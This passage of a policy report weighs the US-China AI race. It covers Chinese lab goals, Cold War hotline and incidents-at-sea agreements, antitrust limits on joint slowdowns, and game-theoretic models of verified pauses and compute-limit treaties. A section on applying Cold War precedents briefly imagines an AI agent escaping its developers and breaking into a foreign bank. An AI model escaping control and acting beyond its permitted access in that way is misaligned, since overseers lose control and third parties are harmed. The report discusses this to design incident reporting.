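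The main reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that Chinese companies are competing. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin criticises the idea of a decisive finish line but still says "the competition with China is real". In September 2026 Alibaba announced plans to train a model with five to ten trillion parameters, up from 2.4 trillion, and to have more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2032 (ABC News, *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans*, 2026). Cheaper Chinese models are already winning customers in the United States. An American developer that slowed down alone would probably lose some business to them, even if the Chinese government had no interest in superintelligence.

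A commentator at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, but doubts that reaching it first would be decisive. Commercial competition can still be fast even if the winner gains no decisive strategic advantage.

### What Chinese laboratories and officials say they want

Chinese government plans partly support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. The AI+ Initiative, the country's main AI strategy, aims to spread AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. The five-year plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's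 computing power, as a national crash programme would require.

Some Chinese laboratories are much more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May that the company cared only about making its models more intelligent, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (Li, 2026) describes a transcript in which Liang says he isn't trying to maximise revenue or become the next Tencent. He prioritises coding agents partly because they could speed up DeepSeek's research.

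Zhipu AI has a similar goal. In July its chief scientist, Tang Jie, told staff that the company would spend the next two years on long tasks, systems of autonomous agents, models that train themselves entirely, and safety governance. Two days earlier Zhipu had sold HK\$31.4 billion (about US\$4 billion) of new shares and said it would spend all the money by the end of 2027, according to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, sounds less hurried. He called the race a "long-term game" (Deng, 2026, *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*).

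The claim that China isn't racing to AGI describes its government better than its labs. But a lab can want AGI without wanting to dominate the world with it. Liang reportedly plans to keep DeepSeek's strongest models open, which would be a strange choice if he were trying to preserve a decisive lead.

Chinese developers also have far less money. In June, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax were together worth about \$200 billion by Jiang's figures, or about a ninth of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. They also face commercial pressure at home. Three large companies from elsewhere in the technology industry have started building their own models, according to The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*. DeepSeek is somewhat sheltered because Liang himself put in about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan it raised. But he wants AGI for its own sake,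 so relieving commercial pressure might not slow him much.

Chinese officials publicly reject the idea of a race. In June the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). After Amodei and other American executives called for a slowdown in September, her colleague Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, as reported in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). These statements are weak evidence of what Beijing intends, since a country short of advanced chips benefits from calling for openness. Amodei had also asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*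 (2026), so Beijing could easily see his call for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back.

### Prestige and the race to the Moon

Governments also compete for prestige, meaning the respect of other countries and of their own citizens. The Apollo programme shows how much they will pay for it. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit, and days later an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed. President Kennedy asked his vice-president to find a space programme that promised "dramatic results in which we could win". A Moon landing was so far beyond either country's abilities that the Soviet lead in rockets would matter less. The next year, Kennedy privately told the head of NASA that he was "not that interested in space".

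Apollo cost about \$26 billion, roughly \$260 billion in 2020 prices, and NASA took more than 4 percent of federal spending at its peak in 1966. The Moon landing barely changed the military balance. Soviet nuclear forces were still fairly weak when Kennedy set the goal, but by the time of the landing in 1969, each side could devastate the other even after being attacked. Mutual nuclear vulnerability didn't end the contest for prestige. It may even have made such contests more attractive, because they let the superpowers compete without fighting.

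Apollo also shows how a race for prestige affects safety. The hurried programme had filled the spacecraft's cabin with pure oxygen and flammable material, and in January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts. NASA then flew no crews for 21 months while it redesigned the spacecraft, and still reached the Moon first. Kennedy's goal had included bringing the astronauts back safely, so losing a crew on the mission would have spoiled the victory. The Soviet Union also lost a cosmonaut that April and stopped crewed flights for 18 months, so the American pause put NASA at less of a disadvantage. A serious AI accident might harm many more people than a few volunteers, and the company responsible might be able to hide it.

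The Moon race had an obvious end, and American spending on space fell once it was over. The AI race has no such endpoint, so leaders can choose what counts as winning. Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins doesn't define it. Transformer reports that David Sacks, then his AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which depends more on sales than on reaching AGI first.

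China's leaders also want prestige. In 2017 the State Council set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In May 2026 the foreign ministry described China and the United States as "two leading AI powers", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media saw the US request for AI talks as a sign that Washington feared losing ground, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. China could gain this kind of prestige with cheap models and diplomacy. Racing to build superintelligence first would be much more dangerous, so it matters which achievements leaders choose as a source of prestige.

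### Regulation and antitrust law

The case for exempting AI companies from regulation usually has three steps: safety rules slow development, the delay lets China win, and a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe for national security. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". The House of Representatives came close to this policy in May 2025, when it passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that never became law. Abiri disputes the second step, arguing that a few months gained by dropping safety rules wouldn't produce a lasting lead, since the measured gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months.

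If nuclear deterrence survives, the third step weakens as well. A Chinese lead could still matter for hacking or a war over Taiwan, but a short delay no longer threatens the survival of the United States. The remaining argument is mostly that rules would cost American companies sales. Banks and drug companies make the same argument, and legislators weigh it against the harm that the rules would prevent. Abiri says that good regulation often speeds up innovation. That is harder to believe of a rule that makes a company wait before releasing a model, though such a rule could still be worthwhile.

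A law can also let companies slow down without losing American customers to less careful rivals, by requiring every developer selling in the United States to do the same tests. American companies could still lose customers abroad, and people could still download Chinese models.

Companies would find it harder to arrange this among themselves. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman thought safety work did not have to wait for one.

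The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives aren't enough by themselves. But if the companies did agree to delay their models, good intentions might not protect them. A professional society once forbade engineers to bid against one another on price, and argued in court that cheap engineering was dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a defence for suppressing competition.

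Agreements between companies to slow down deserve suspicion. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled the case. AI companies exempted from antitrust law could likewise use safety meetings to protect their profits or keep out new competitors. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

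Guidance would probably be enough to let companies share test results or warn one another about dangerous model behaviour. A joint pause is harder to fit within the law, because the companies would be agreeing on when to release their products, which is one of the main ways they compete. The government could avoid the problem by setting the limit itself. American courts generally protect competitors who jointly lobby for a law, so the companies could ask Congress for a slowdown even if they couldn't legally arrange one themselves.

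## Cold War agreements to prevent accidents

By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each kill millions of the other's people, so each was endangered by the other's mistakes. A faulty Soviet radar, or a colonel who fired without orders, could lead to the destruction of an American city. Neither government could remove that danger alone, so between 1963 and 1988 they signed a series of agreements to prevent accidents, while both kept building weapons. These agreements are probably the best precedent for rivals who want to keep competing over AI but avoid a disaster.

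### The hotline and the 1971 agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to encode, send and translate. Eight months later, the two governments signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) to set up a direct link "for use in time of emergency". The link was a telegraph line, not a telephone, and each government was responsible for its own end. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each side gave the other four sets of machines that printed its own alphabet. They first used the link in 1967, during the Six-Day War, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

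The hotline did not require the two governments to tell each other anything. In 1971 they signed the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (reproduced by the U.S. Department of State), which requires each side to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. Each must also report unidentified objects on its warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could lead to war, and must announce missile launches that will leave its territory in the other's direction.

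Each side also promised to maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use "as it deems necessary", which left it free to decide what was adequate. There were no inspections. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Soviet Union had also wanted restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft. The agreement contains no such restrictions, which would have constrained the forces themselves.

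### Rules for two navies

Through the 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped each other, shone lights into each other's bridges and practised attacks on one another. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes at the carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on the plane. The United States had proposed talks two months earlier, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

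Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, describes the terms of the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement. Ships near one another must keep far enough apart to avoid a collision. They may not simulate attacks, shine lights at the other side's bridge, or obstruct ships that are launching aircraft or refuelling. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. Ships must show the proper signal when their submarines are exercising nearby. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the agreement sets no fixed distances because the negotiators settled for general rules of conduct and left distances for later. The captain of a spy ship must avoid "embarrassing or endangering" the ship under watch, and has to judge what that means.

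Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. The two navies exchange complaints through the naval attachés in each capital and meet once a year to review them. A 1973 protocol also banned simulated attacks on non-military ships.

The annual meetings continued through some very bad years. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States complained of eight incidents around one ship, the USS Harlan County. The navy considered postponing that year's review, but a Pentagon lawyer pointed out that the review was the place to complain about violations. The delegation therefore went to Moscow but skipped the extravagant social programme. The Soviet officers kept saying that it wasn't their navy that had invaded Afghanistan, as Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary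 IncSea Celebrations*.

### Whether incidents fell

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. In 1973 nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War without a serious incident. In 1985 John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The figures of 100 and 40 come second-hand from a 2009 article, and most of the testimony comes from American officials who were proud of the agreement. The agreement also took effect just as relations were improving for other reasons, and when the Soviet navy had more experience of the open ocean, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

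The responses to particular complaints are more convincing. Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at an annual meeting, the harassment stopped. The Americans also changed their procedures after the Soviets complained about how American fighters approached their bombers. In September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreck. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) reports that the United States protested through the agreement's channel and the harassment ended. There was hardly any goodwill between the two countries at the time, so goodwill can't explain why it ended.

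The agreement did little where the two sides disagreed about the law. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed.

### Notice of missile launches

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow. The text of the agreement, which the Conference on Disarmament circulated in its *Letter Dated 8 March 1988*, mostly covers fax equipment. Both centres were to use the same make and model of fax machine, connected by two satellite circuits. Their staff handle routine notices, such as announcements of missile tests, so that presidents don't have to use a hotline for them. Either side may also send extra messages as a gesture of goodwill. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for warnings about cyber incidents as well.

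The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, made a year after the centres, requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching any long-range missile from land or from a submarine. The notice lets the other side know that the launch is a test, but reveals very little else. It must give the date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will come down, and it is good for four days in case of delays. For a submarine launch, the notice need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean, so it doesn't reveal where the submarine is. The notifying side also decides how large an impact area to declare.

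Russia and the United States still seem to be honouring this agreement after the expiry of New START. Alberque and colleagues infer this partly from the absence of accusations, because most of the records are confidential. Russia even gave notice before it fired its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in 2024.

In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to a more ambitious plan, a joint centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data around the clock. It never opened, because the two governments disagreed over missile defence and couldn't settle who would pay, who would be liable or how to handle taxes. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last, while broad, intrusive ones tend to fail.

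Nobody knows how often an unannounced test would have caused a panic, so it's impossible to say whether launch notices have prevented a war. To be useful, a notice has to reach the people watching the radar. In 1995 Russian officers briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the warning hadn't reached the radar crews.

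### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. In the early 1960s the United States kept many nuclear weapons in allied countries. American officials wanted the locks because they feared "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", according to documents quoted by the National Security Archive. President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to European allies until plans for the locks were under way.

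In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea of the locks in a public speech, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union. The United States kept the detailed engineering secret because a thief who understood the circuits might get past the lock on a stolen American weapon. Later locks were also so deep inside the warhead that explaining them would have revealed part of its design. The Soviet Union eventually fitted its own locks, though it's unclear how much the American disclosure had to do with it.

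American cities were safer if Soviet officers couldn't fire missiles without orders, so the United States gained from locks on Soviet weapons even if it got nothing in return. The locks didn't make Soviet bombs more powerful. At most, they might have let Soviet leaders spread their weapons more widely, because the leaders would have worried less about losing control of them.

Jeffrey Ding has compared this case with other American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China, some of which failed. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), he found that a government can share a simple idea at little risk, but sharing complex technology requires engineers from both sides to work together, which risks exposing each side's secrets.

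AI safety methods are often closer to the complex case, and many also make AI more capable. Training models on human ratings of their answers began largely as safety research, and it later made chatbots good enough to sell. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) therefore suggests that it may be safer to talk with China about risk management and incident reporting instead of technical matters.

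Whether to share such a method depends partly on how much it matters to be first. Suppose it would lower the chance that a rival's AI causes a catastrophe by $a$, but raise the rival's chance of arriving first by $b$. In the notation of the earlier model, where $W$ is the payoff from winning, $L$ from losing and $D$ from a catastrophe, sharing pays, roughly, when

$$a\,|D| > b\,(W-L)$$

In an invented example, $a$ is 2 percentage points, $b$ is 10 points and $D$ is −9, so the left side is 0.18. If $W$ is 1 and $L$ is −1, the right side is 0.2 and the leader should keep the method secret. If nuclear deterrence survives and the payoffs shrink to 0.25 and −0.25, the right side falls to 0.05 and the leader should give the method away. The Cold War case fits this pattern because a lock added almost nothing to Soviet power, so $b$ was close to zero.

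### Testing the precedent on AI

The Cold War agreements needed little verification because the events they covered were hard to hide, so a government that broke its word would usually get caught. A captain could see a Soviet destroyer cutting across his bow, and American satellites could detect a missile launch whether or not Moscow had announced it.

AI failures can stay hidden even from the people responsible, as when Anthropic didn't discover a January break-in until August. If a Chinese laboratory reported no incidents for a year, American officials couldn't tell whether it had been careful, had missed something or was lying. A duty to report would still reveal some failures, but the parties to an agreement could infer much less from a lack of reports than they can with missiles.

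The 1971 agreement's duty to report unusual events may apply better to AI. Under a version of that agreement, each government could tell the other when an AI system had escaped its developers, or when it found agents it couldn't identify on its own networks. If an escaped American agent broke into a Chinese bank, the Chinese government might well mistake this for an American attack. A quick message explaining the accident could prevent retaliation, and it would be more believable if it included technical details that helped the bank shut the agent out. Officials could still pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so these messages would work less well after repeated incidents.

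Such warnings would benefit both countries, as launch notices did, provided that both believe the danger is real. Estimates of AI risk vary enormously, whereas by 1963 hardly anyone in either government doubted that a nuclear accident could be disastrous.

It is also less clear who would hold the talks. The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked through naval officers who understood each other's jobs and could change a procedure by giving an order. Most of the people who understand AI failures work for private companies. The US government can't order OpenAI to change its training methods the way it could order a pilot to keep his distance, though Congress could require companies to report incidents. The companies would also worry that a frank report might reveal their methods to competitors.

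Perry World House thinks people often overstate how much private developers and rapid change hinder agreements on AI. Commercial standards and tests are partly public, so negotiators can refer to them more easily than to a secret weapons programme. Armed forces also absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement on military AI wouldn't go out of date as fast as the models do. This is persuasive for AI in weapons and command systems, but less so for laboratory accidents, which can happen months before any army knows the model exists.

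A safety agreement on AI could also avoid limiting the number of chips, data centres and researchers, just as the naval agreement did not limit the number of ships. The two sides could sign it without first agreeing on who was ahead.

### The record between the United States and China

Washington and Beijing have been trying to build something similar for almost thirty years, with much less success. In January 1998 their defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which requires little more than an annual meeting. They avoided the Soviet model partly because of its name. Alberque and colleagues say China objected that such an agreement implied hostility, while the U.S. Naval Institute attributes a similar worry to the American delegation.

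The encounters continued. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane about 70 miles from Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days. In March 2009 two Chinese cargo ships, directed by three government vessels, tried to snag the sonar cable of the USNS Impeccable and then stopped directly in front of the American ship.

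Pedrozo, a retired navy lawyer who had worked on the 1998 talks, thought copying the Soviet agreement would be a mistake. One of his reasons, that the Chinese navy was too weak to be treated as an equal, is now badly out of date, but two others still apply. The Soviet and American navies both wanted to sail freely across the world's oceans, while China thinks foreign warships need its permission to operate in a wide zone off its coast. And most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from law enforcement and civilian vessels, which an agreement between navies wouldn't cover. Similarly, two governments could make careful promises about their own AI projects while the most dangerous work went on in companies.

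In 2014 the United States and China agreed on non-binding rules for encounters at sea, and a year later on rules for the air. The written rules resemble the 1972 US-Soviet agreement, but China refuses to apply them in waters where it claims sovereignty, and many of the encounters take place there.

The telephone lines have a mixed record too. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had one since 2008, but a caller has to give 48 hours' notice except in an emergency. Many attempts to call have failed, partly because the Communist Party wants political control over such calls. Some have succeeded, and in 2019 China placed a call itself for the first time. But in August 2022 it cut off all defence talks with the United States, and most of them resumed only after Xi Jinping met Joe Biden in November 2023. The Pentagon complains that China treats military contacts "as a tool to punish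 or reward" American behaviour. The Soviet navy, by contrast, kept up its annual reviews with the US Navy even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of a Korean airliner.

Other countries also leave their hotlines unused. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. It had several hotlines to Islamabad but used none of them, and admitted the mistake two days later at a press conference. The two countries' agreement on missile tests didn't cover cruise missiles.

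China has a reasonable argument for its reluctance. If American captains know exactly how a close encounter will go, they can sail near the Chinese coast more often. Some risk of an accident keeps them away, so from Beijing's point of view a safety rule would mostly protect the intruder. China might see AI safety agreements the same way, as letting the leading country continue with less worry.

But China accepts some such agreements. It has exchanged launch notices with Russia since 2009. In September 2024 it told the United States and several other countries before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. Chinese and American experts also still meet, though official cooperation on nuclear security has stopped. In July 2026 a group from both countries discussed nuclear security at a centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together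 ten years earlier, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. Officials in the current talks on AI could start with a similarly limited notice, which would reveal little and wouldn't require either country to give up a claim.

### A steadier competition at the same speed

None of these agreements slowed the arms race. The Soviet stockpile was still growing fifteen years after the 1971 agreement, and both navies kept building ships. Hotlines and incident reports will do little to slow AI development, and politicians might even cite them as proof that they have dealt with the danger.

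A safety agreement could also backfire by making racing more attractive, as safety research did in one of the earlier models. In the report's first example, racing raised the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 7 percent and was worthwhile if the prize was more than a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. If an agreement cut both risks by a fifth, to 4 and 5.6 percent, racing would add only 1.6 percentage points and would be worthwhile if the prize was more than 8 percent of the loss. A government that valued the prize at 9 percent of the loss would hold back without the agreement, at a risk of 5 percent, but would race with it, at a risk of 5.6 percent.

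If the agreement cut the risks by half instead, the same government would race at a risk of 3.5 percent, and everyone would be safer than before. The break-even point is a cut of about 29 percent. This problem hardly arose with the hotline or the launch notices, because neither made it safer to build another missile. It is more likely to arise with shared alignment methods, because they reduce the danger that makes a developer slow down.

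## Treaty limits, shared safety standards and slowing down compared

Agreements to prevent accidents leave each country free to develop AI as fast as it likes. To reduce the danger from speed as well, governments could sign a treaty limiting AI development, or one government could slow down its own companies. Four questions help compare these two options with shared safety standards: what has to be verified, what a cheater would gain, who has to agree, and how much risk the option removes.

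### What a cheat would gain

If nuclear deterrence survives, it mostly affects the second question. Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models two countries that have agreed to pause. $Y$ is the value a country keeps regardless of who leads, provided there is no catastrophe, and $Z$ is the extra value of strategic control. If both countries keep the agreement, each expects half of $Z$. If one cheats and the other doesn't respond, the cheater gets all of $Z$.

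Gan assumes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries pause and 20 percent if one secretly continues. Pausing costs 0.2 and developing costs 0.8. The payoffs are therefore

$$\text{Keep the agreement: } 0.9\left(Y+\tfrac{Z}{2}\right)-0.2$$

$$\text{Cheat: } 0.8(Y+Z)-0.8$$

and the gain from cheating is the difference, $0.35Z-0.1Y-0.6$. Gan's example uses $Y=1$ and $Z=4$. As in Gan's model of competing laboratories, surviving deterrence moves some of what is at stake out of the prize, so $Z$ falls and $Y$ rises. The last two rows of the table are invented examples of such a shift.

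| $Y$ | $Z$ | Keep the agreement | Cheat | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.95 | 3.2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.4 | 3.2 | −0.2 |

In the last row, cheating doesn't pay even if nobody can ever detect it.

The threat meant to deter cheating in the middle row may not be credible. In Gan's model, a country punishes cheating by restarting its own programme. With $Y=2$ and $Z=3$, a country that discovers a secret programme gets 1.4 by continuing to wait and only 1.3 by racing, because a race between the two countries carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. A country that feels safe behind its nuclear weapons might therefore tolerate the cheating, and its rival can predict this. But cheating gains the rival only 0.25, so a milder punishment, such as cutting off chips or trade, could deter it.

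A secure nuclear deterrent doesn't help detect cheating on a treaty. A government with nuclear-armed submarines at sea still can't tell whether a data centre in Inner Mongolia is serving customers or training a forbidden model. Nuclear weapons can also protect a state that cheats, because it can expel inspectors with little fear of invasion, as North Korea did in 2009.

### Limits on training and compute

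The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents its recommendation, Plan A, as a detailed scenario. Its authors think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 not to race, pause development in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. If they had not acted, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

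In Gan's summary, the two countries would check the pause by declaring their computing power and having inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers would train models only in audited clusters and make their research transparent.

Chips are probably the easiest part of a treaty limit to check. Very few companies can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors can compare what the factories shipped with what they find in data centres. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100-type chips would also need well over 100 megawatts, about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes use. Inspectors could still miss such a cluster, particularly if a country made its own chips and hid some of them.

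A stricter treaty can increase the reward for breaking it, because the value of a secret cluster of 100,000 chips depends on how many chips everyone else has. If each country keeps millions of chips in audited data centres, the others can respond with far more computing power than the secret cluster has. But if countries had destroyed most of the world's AI chips under a treaty, that cluster might be the largest anywhere.

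The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, has drafted much tighter limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but leave people free to use current, safe AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the thresholds:

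- Training runs above $10^{22}$ operations require monitoring.
- The treaty bans further training of existing models above $10^{23}$ operations.
- It bans all training above $10^{24}$.
- It covers clusters with the power of 16 or more H100 chips.

By the same rough arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about 19 days to reach the monitoring threshold and five years to reach the $10^{24}$ ceiling. A hobbyist with a gaming computer would be well outside the treaty. But inspectors would have to look for machines that fit in a cupboard, whereas Plan A's inspectors would mainly look for buildings that use as much power as a town.

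A fixed ceiling also becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling sixfold a year, after about two and a half years $10^{24}$ operations would achieve what now takes $10^{26}$. The decline would probably slow once the big companies stopped running large experiments. Still, a treaty has to restrict research too, as Scher and colleagues propose, or keep lowering the ceiling. Research is much harder to inspect than a data centre, because a better training method can fit on a few pages.

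### A pause of one month

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a much shorter pause. The United States would define in advance a point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates technological progress. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when AI had reached that point. The United States would then stop frontier development for a month and hold an international convention.

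Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused as well and didn't steal American models. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy and the treatment of AI systems that might be conscious. They could extend the pause if they needed more time.

Anyone who cheated during a one-month pause would gain very little. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, so the pause would end long before a secret programme could overtake the leader. The inspections could therefore be fairly crude. But the pause itself would remove little risk, so most of the benefit would have to come from the treaties.

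MacAskill expects the United States to make most of the decisions at the convention. He considers the objection that any treaties would have no force, because the United States would soon have all the power. That objection is weaker if nuclear deterrence survives, since the United States would still face rivals it couldn't coerce on vital matters. But those rivals would have less reason to accept terms written by the United States. A month is also very little time to negotiate so many subjects, so diplomats would have to prepare most of the drafts beforehand.

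### How long a verified pause could last

A longer pause needs enough monitoring to make cheating a bad bet. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 by keeping the agreement, 3.2 by cheating successfully and 1.0 if its rival discovers the cheating and restarts the race. If $q$ is the chance of discovery in time, the agreement holds when

$$3.2(1-q)+1.0q \le 2.5$$

so inspectors need only about a 32 percent chance of discovering a secret programme before it overtakes the paused country. That is enough to deter a government that calculates in this way. One that cheats anyway still has a 68 percent chance of success.

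The follower needs 12 months to catch up because about 81 percent of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as it gets closer. But computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster and inspectors have less time to find it.

| Months into the pause | Time a secret programme needs to catch up | Average time to discovery that deters it |
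|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

Discovering a secret programme sooner costs more, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In the example, the best monitoring that both countries would pay for takes 18 months on average to discover a programme. The agreement therefore lasts until about month 19 of a planned 36. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 32, when a country that cheated would no longer have time to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could never start.

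Plan A's five-year pause looks far too long by this test, but the dates depend on invented payoffs. If the value of control fell from 4 to 3 and everything else stayed the same, the agreement would last until about month 30 under Gan's formulas. The two countries could also stop building data centres, which would keep the time needed to catch up from shrinking. However, a follower that had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

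In Gan's main example, the cheat's secret programme overtakes the leader if the leader pauses for the full 36 months. But the leader then restarts and is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Cheating therefore helps the cheat only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. With nuclear deterrents intact, the cheat couldn't use that lead to disarm its rival, though it might use it to spy or to prepare for a war over Taiwan.

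In Gan's scenario, a catastrophe is 80 percent likely if both countries race. A mutual pause of 12 months, with safety research continuing, lowers that to 27 percent, and 24 months lowers it to 7 percent. But these figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from its rival's AI, perhaps by intervening to stop it. It can't safely intervene against a rival with a working nuclear deterrent.

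If each country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 percent. The follower still completes its system, and it has learned about safety only half as fast as the leader. If deterrence survives, a pause is therefore easier to keep but much less useful, unless both countries use it to make their systems safer.

### The arms control "dead zone"

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, think AI is poorly suited to it and place AI in a "dead zone" in their chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs facilities that outsiders can observe, while AI is used throughout the economy. Military and civilian versions of AI also often work in the same way. To confirm that a country wasn't misusing AI, inspectors would have to see its military and commercial secrets.

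An inspection thorough enough to rule out forbidden training could also expose military secrets if civilian and military users share a data centre. If a navy's sonar analysts rent time in the same centre as a bank and a drug company, for example, an inspector might learn which submarines the navy can detect. The navy's government would probably refuse entry or exempt its military sites, and an exempt site is an obvious place to cheat. Secure nuclear forces make some disclosures less dangerous, but no government would want to reveal how well it tracks submarines.

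This argument is strongest against a treaty on how countries may use AI. A limit on total computing power avoids much of the problem, because an inspector can count chips without reading anything on them. A limit on training still has the problem, because developers use the same chips to train new models and serve customers.

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise. Its members might require watermarks that others can verify, separate hardware for military systems or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for approved systems, keep non-members out of valuable markets and help cover compliance costs.

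A cartel like this could make some misunderstandings less likely. A ship's captain who could tell whether an approaching drone was military would be less likely to fire on a civilian one. But the cartel wouldn't stop a civilian laboratory from losing control of AGI. The threat of exclusion would also work better among American allies than between the United States and China, which already exclude many of each other's AI products.

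### Shared standards and the talks between Trump and Xi

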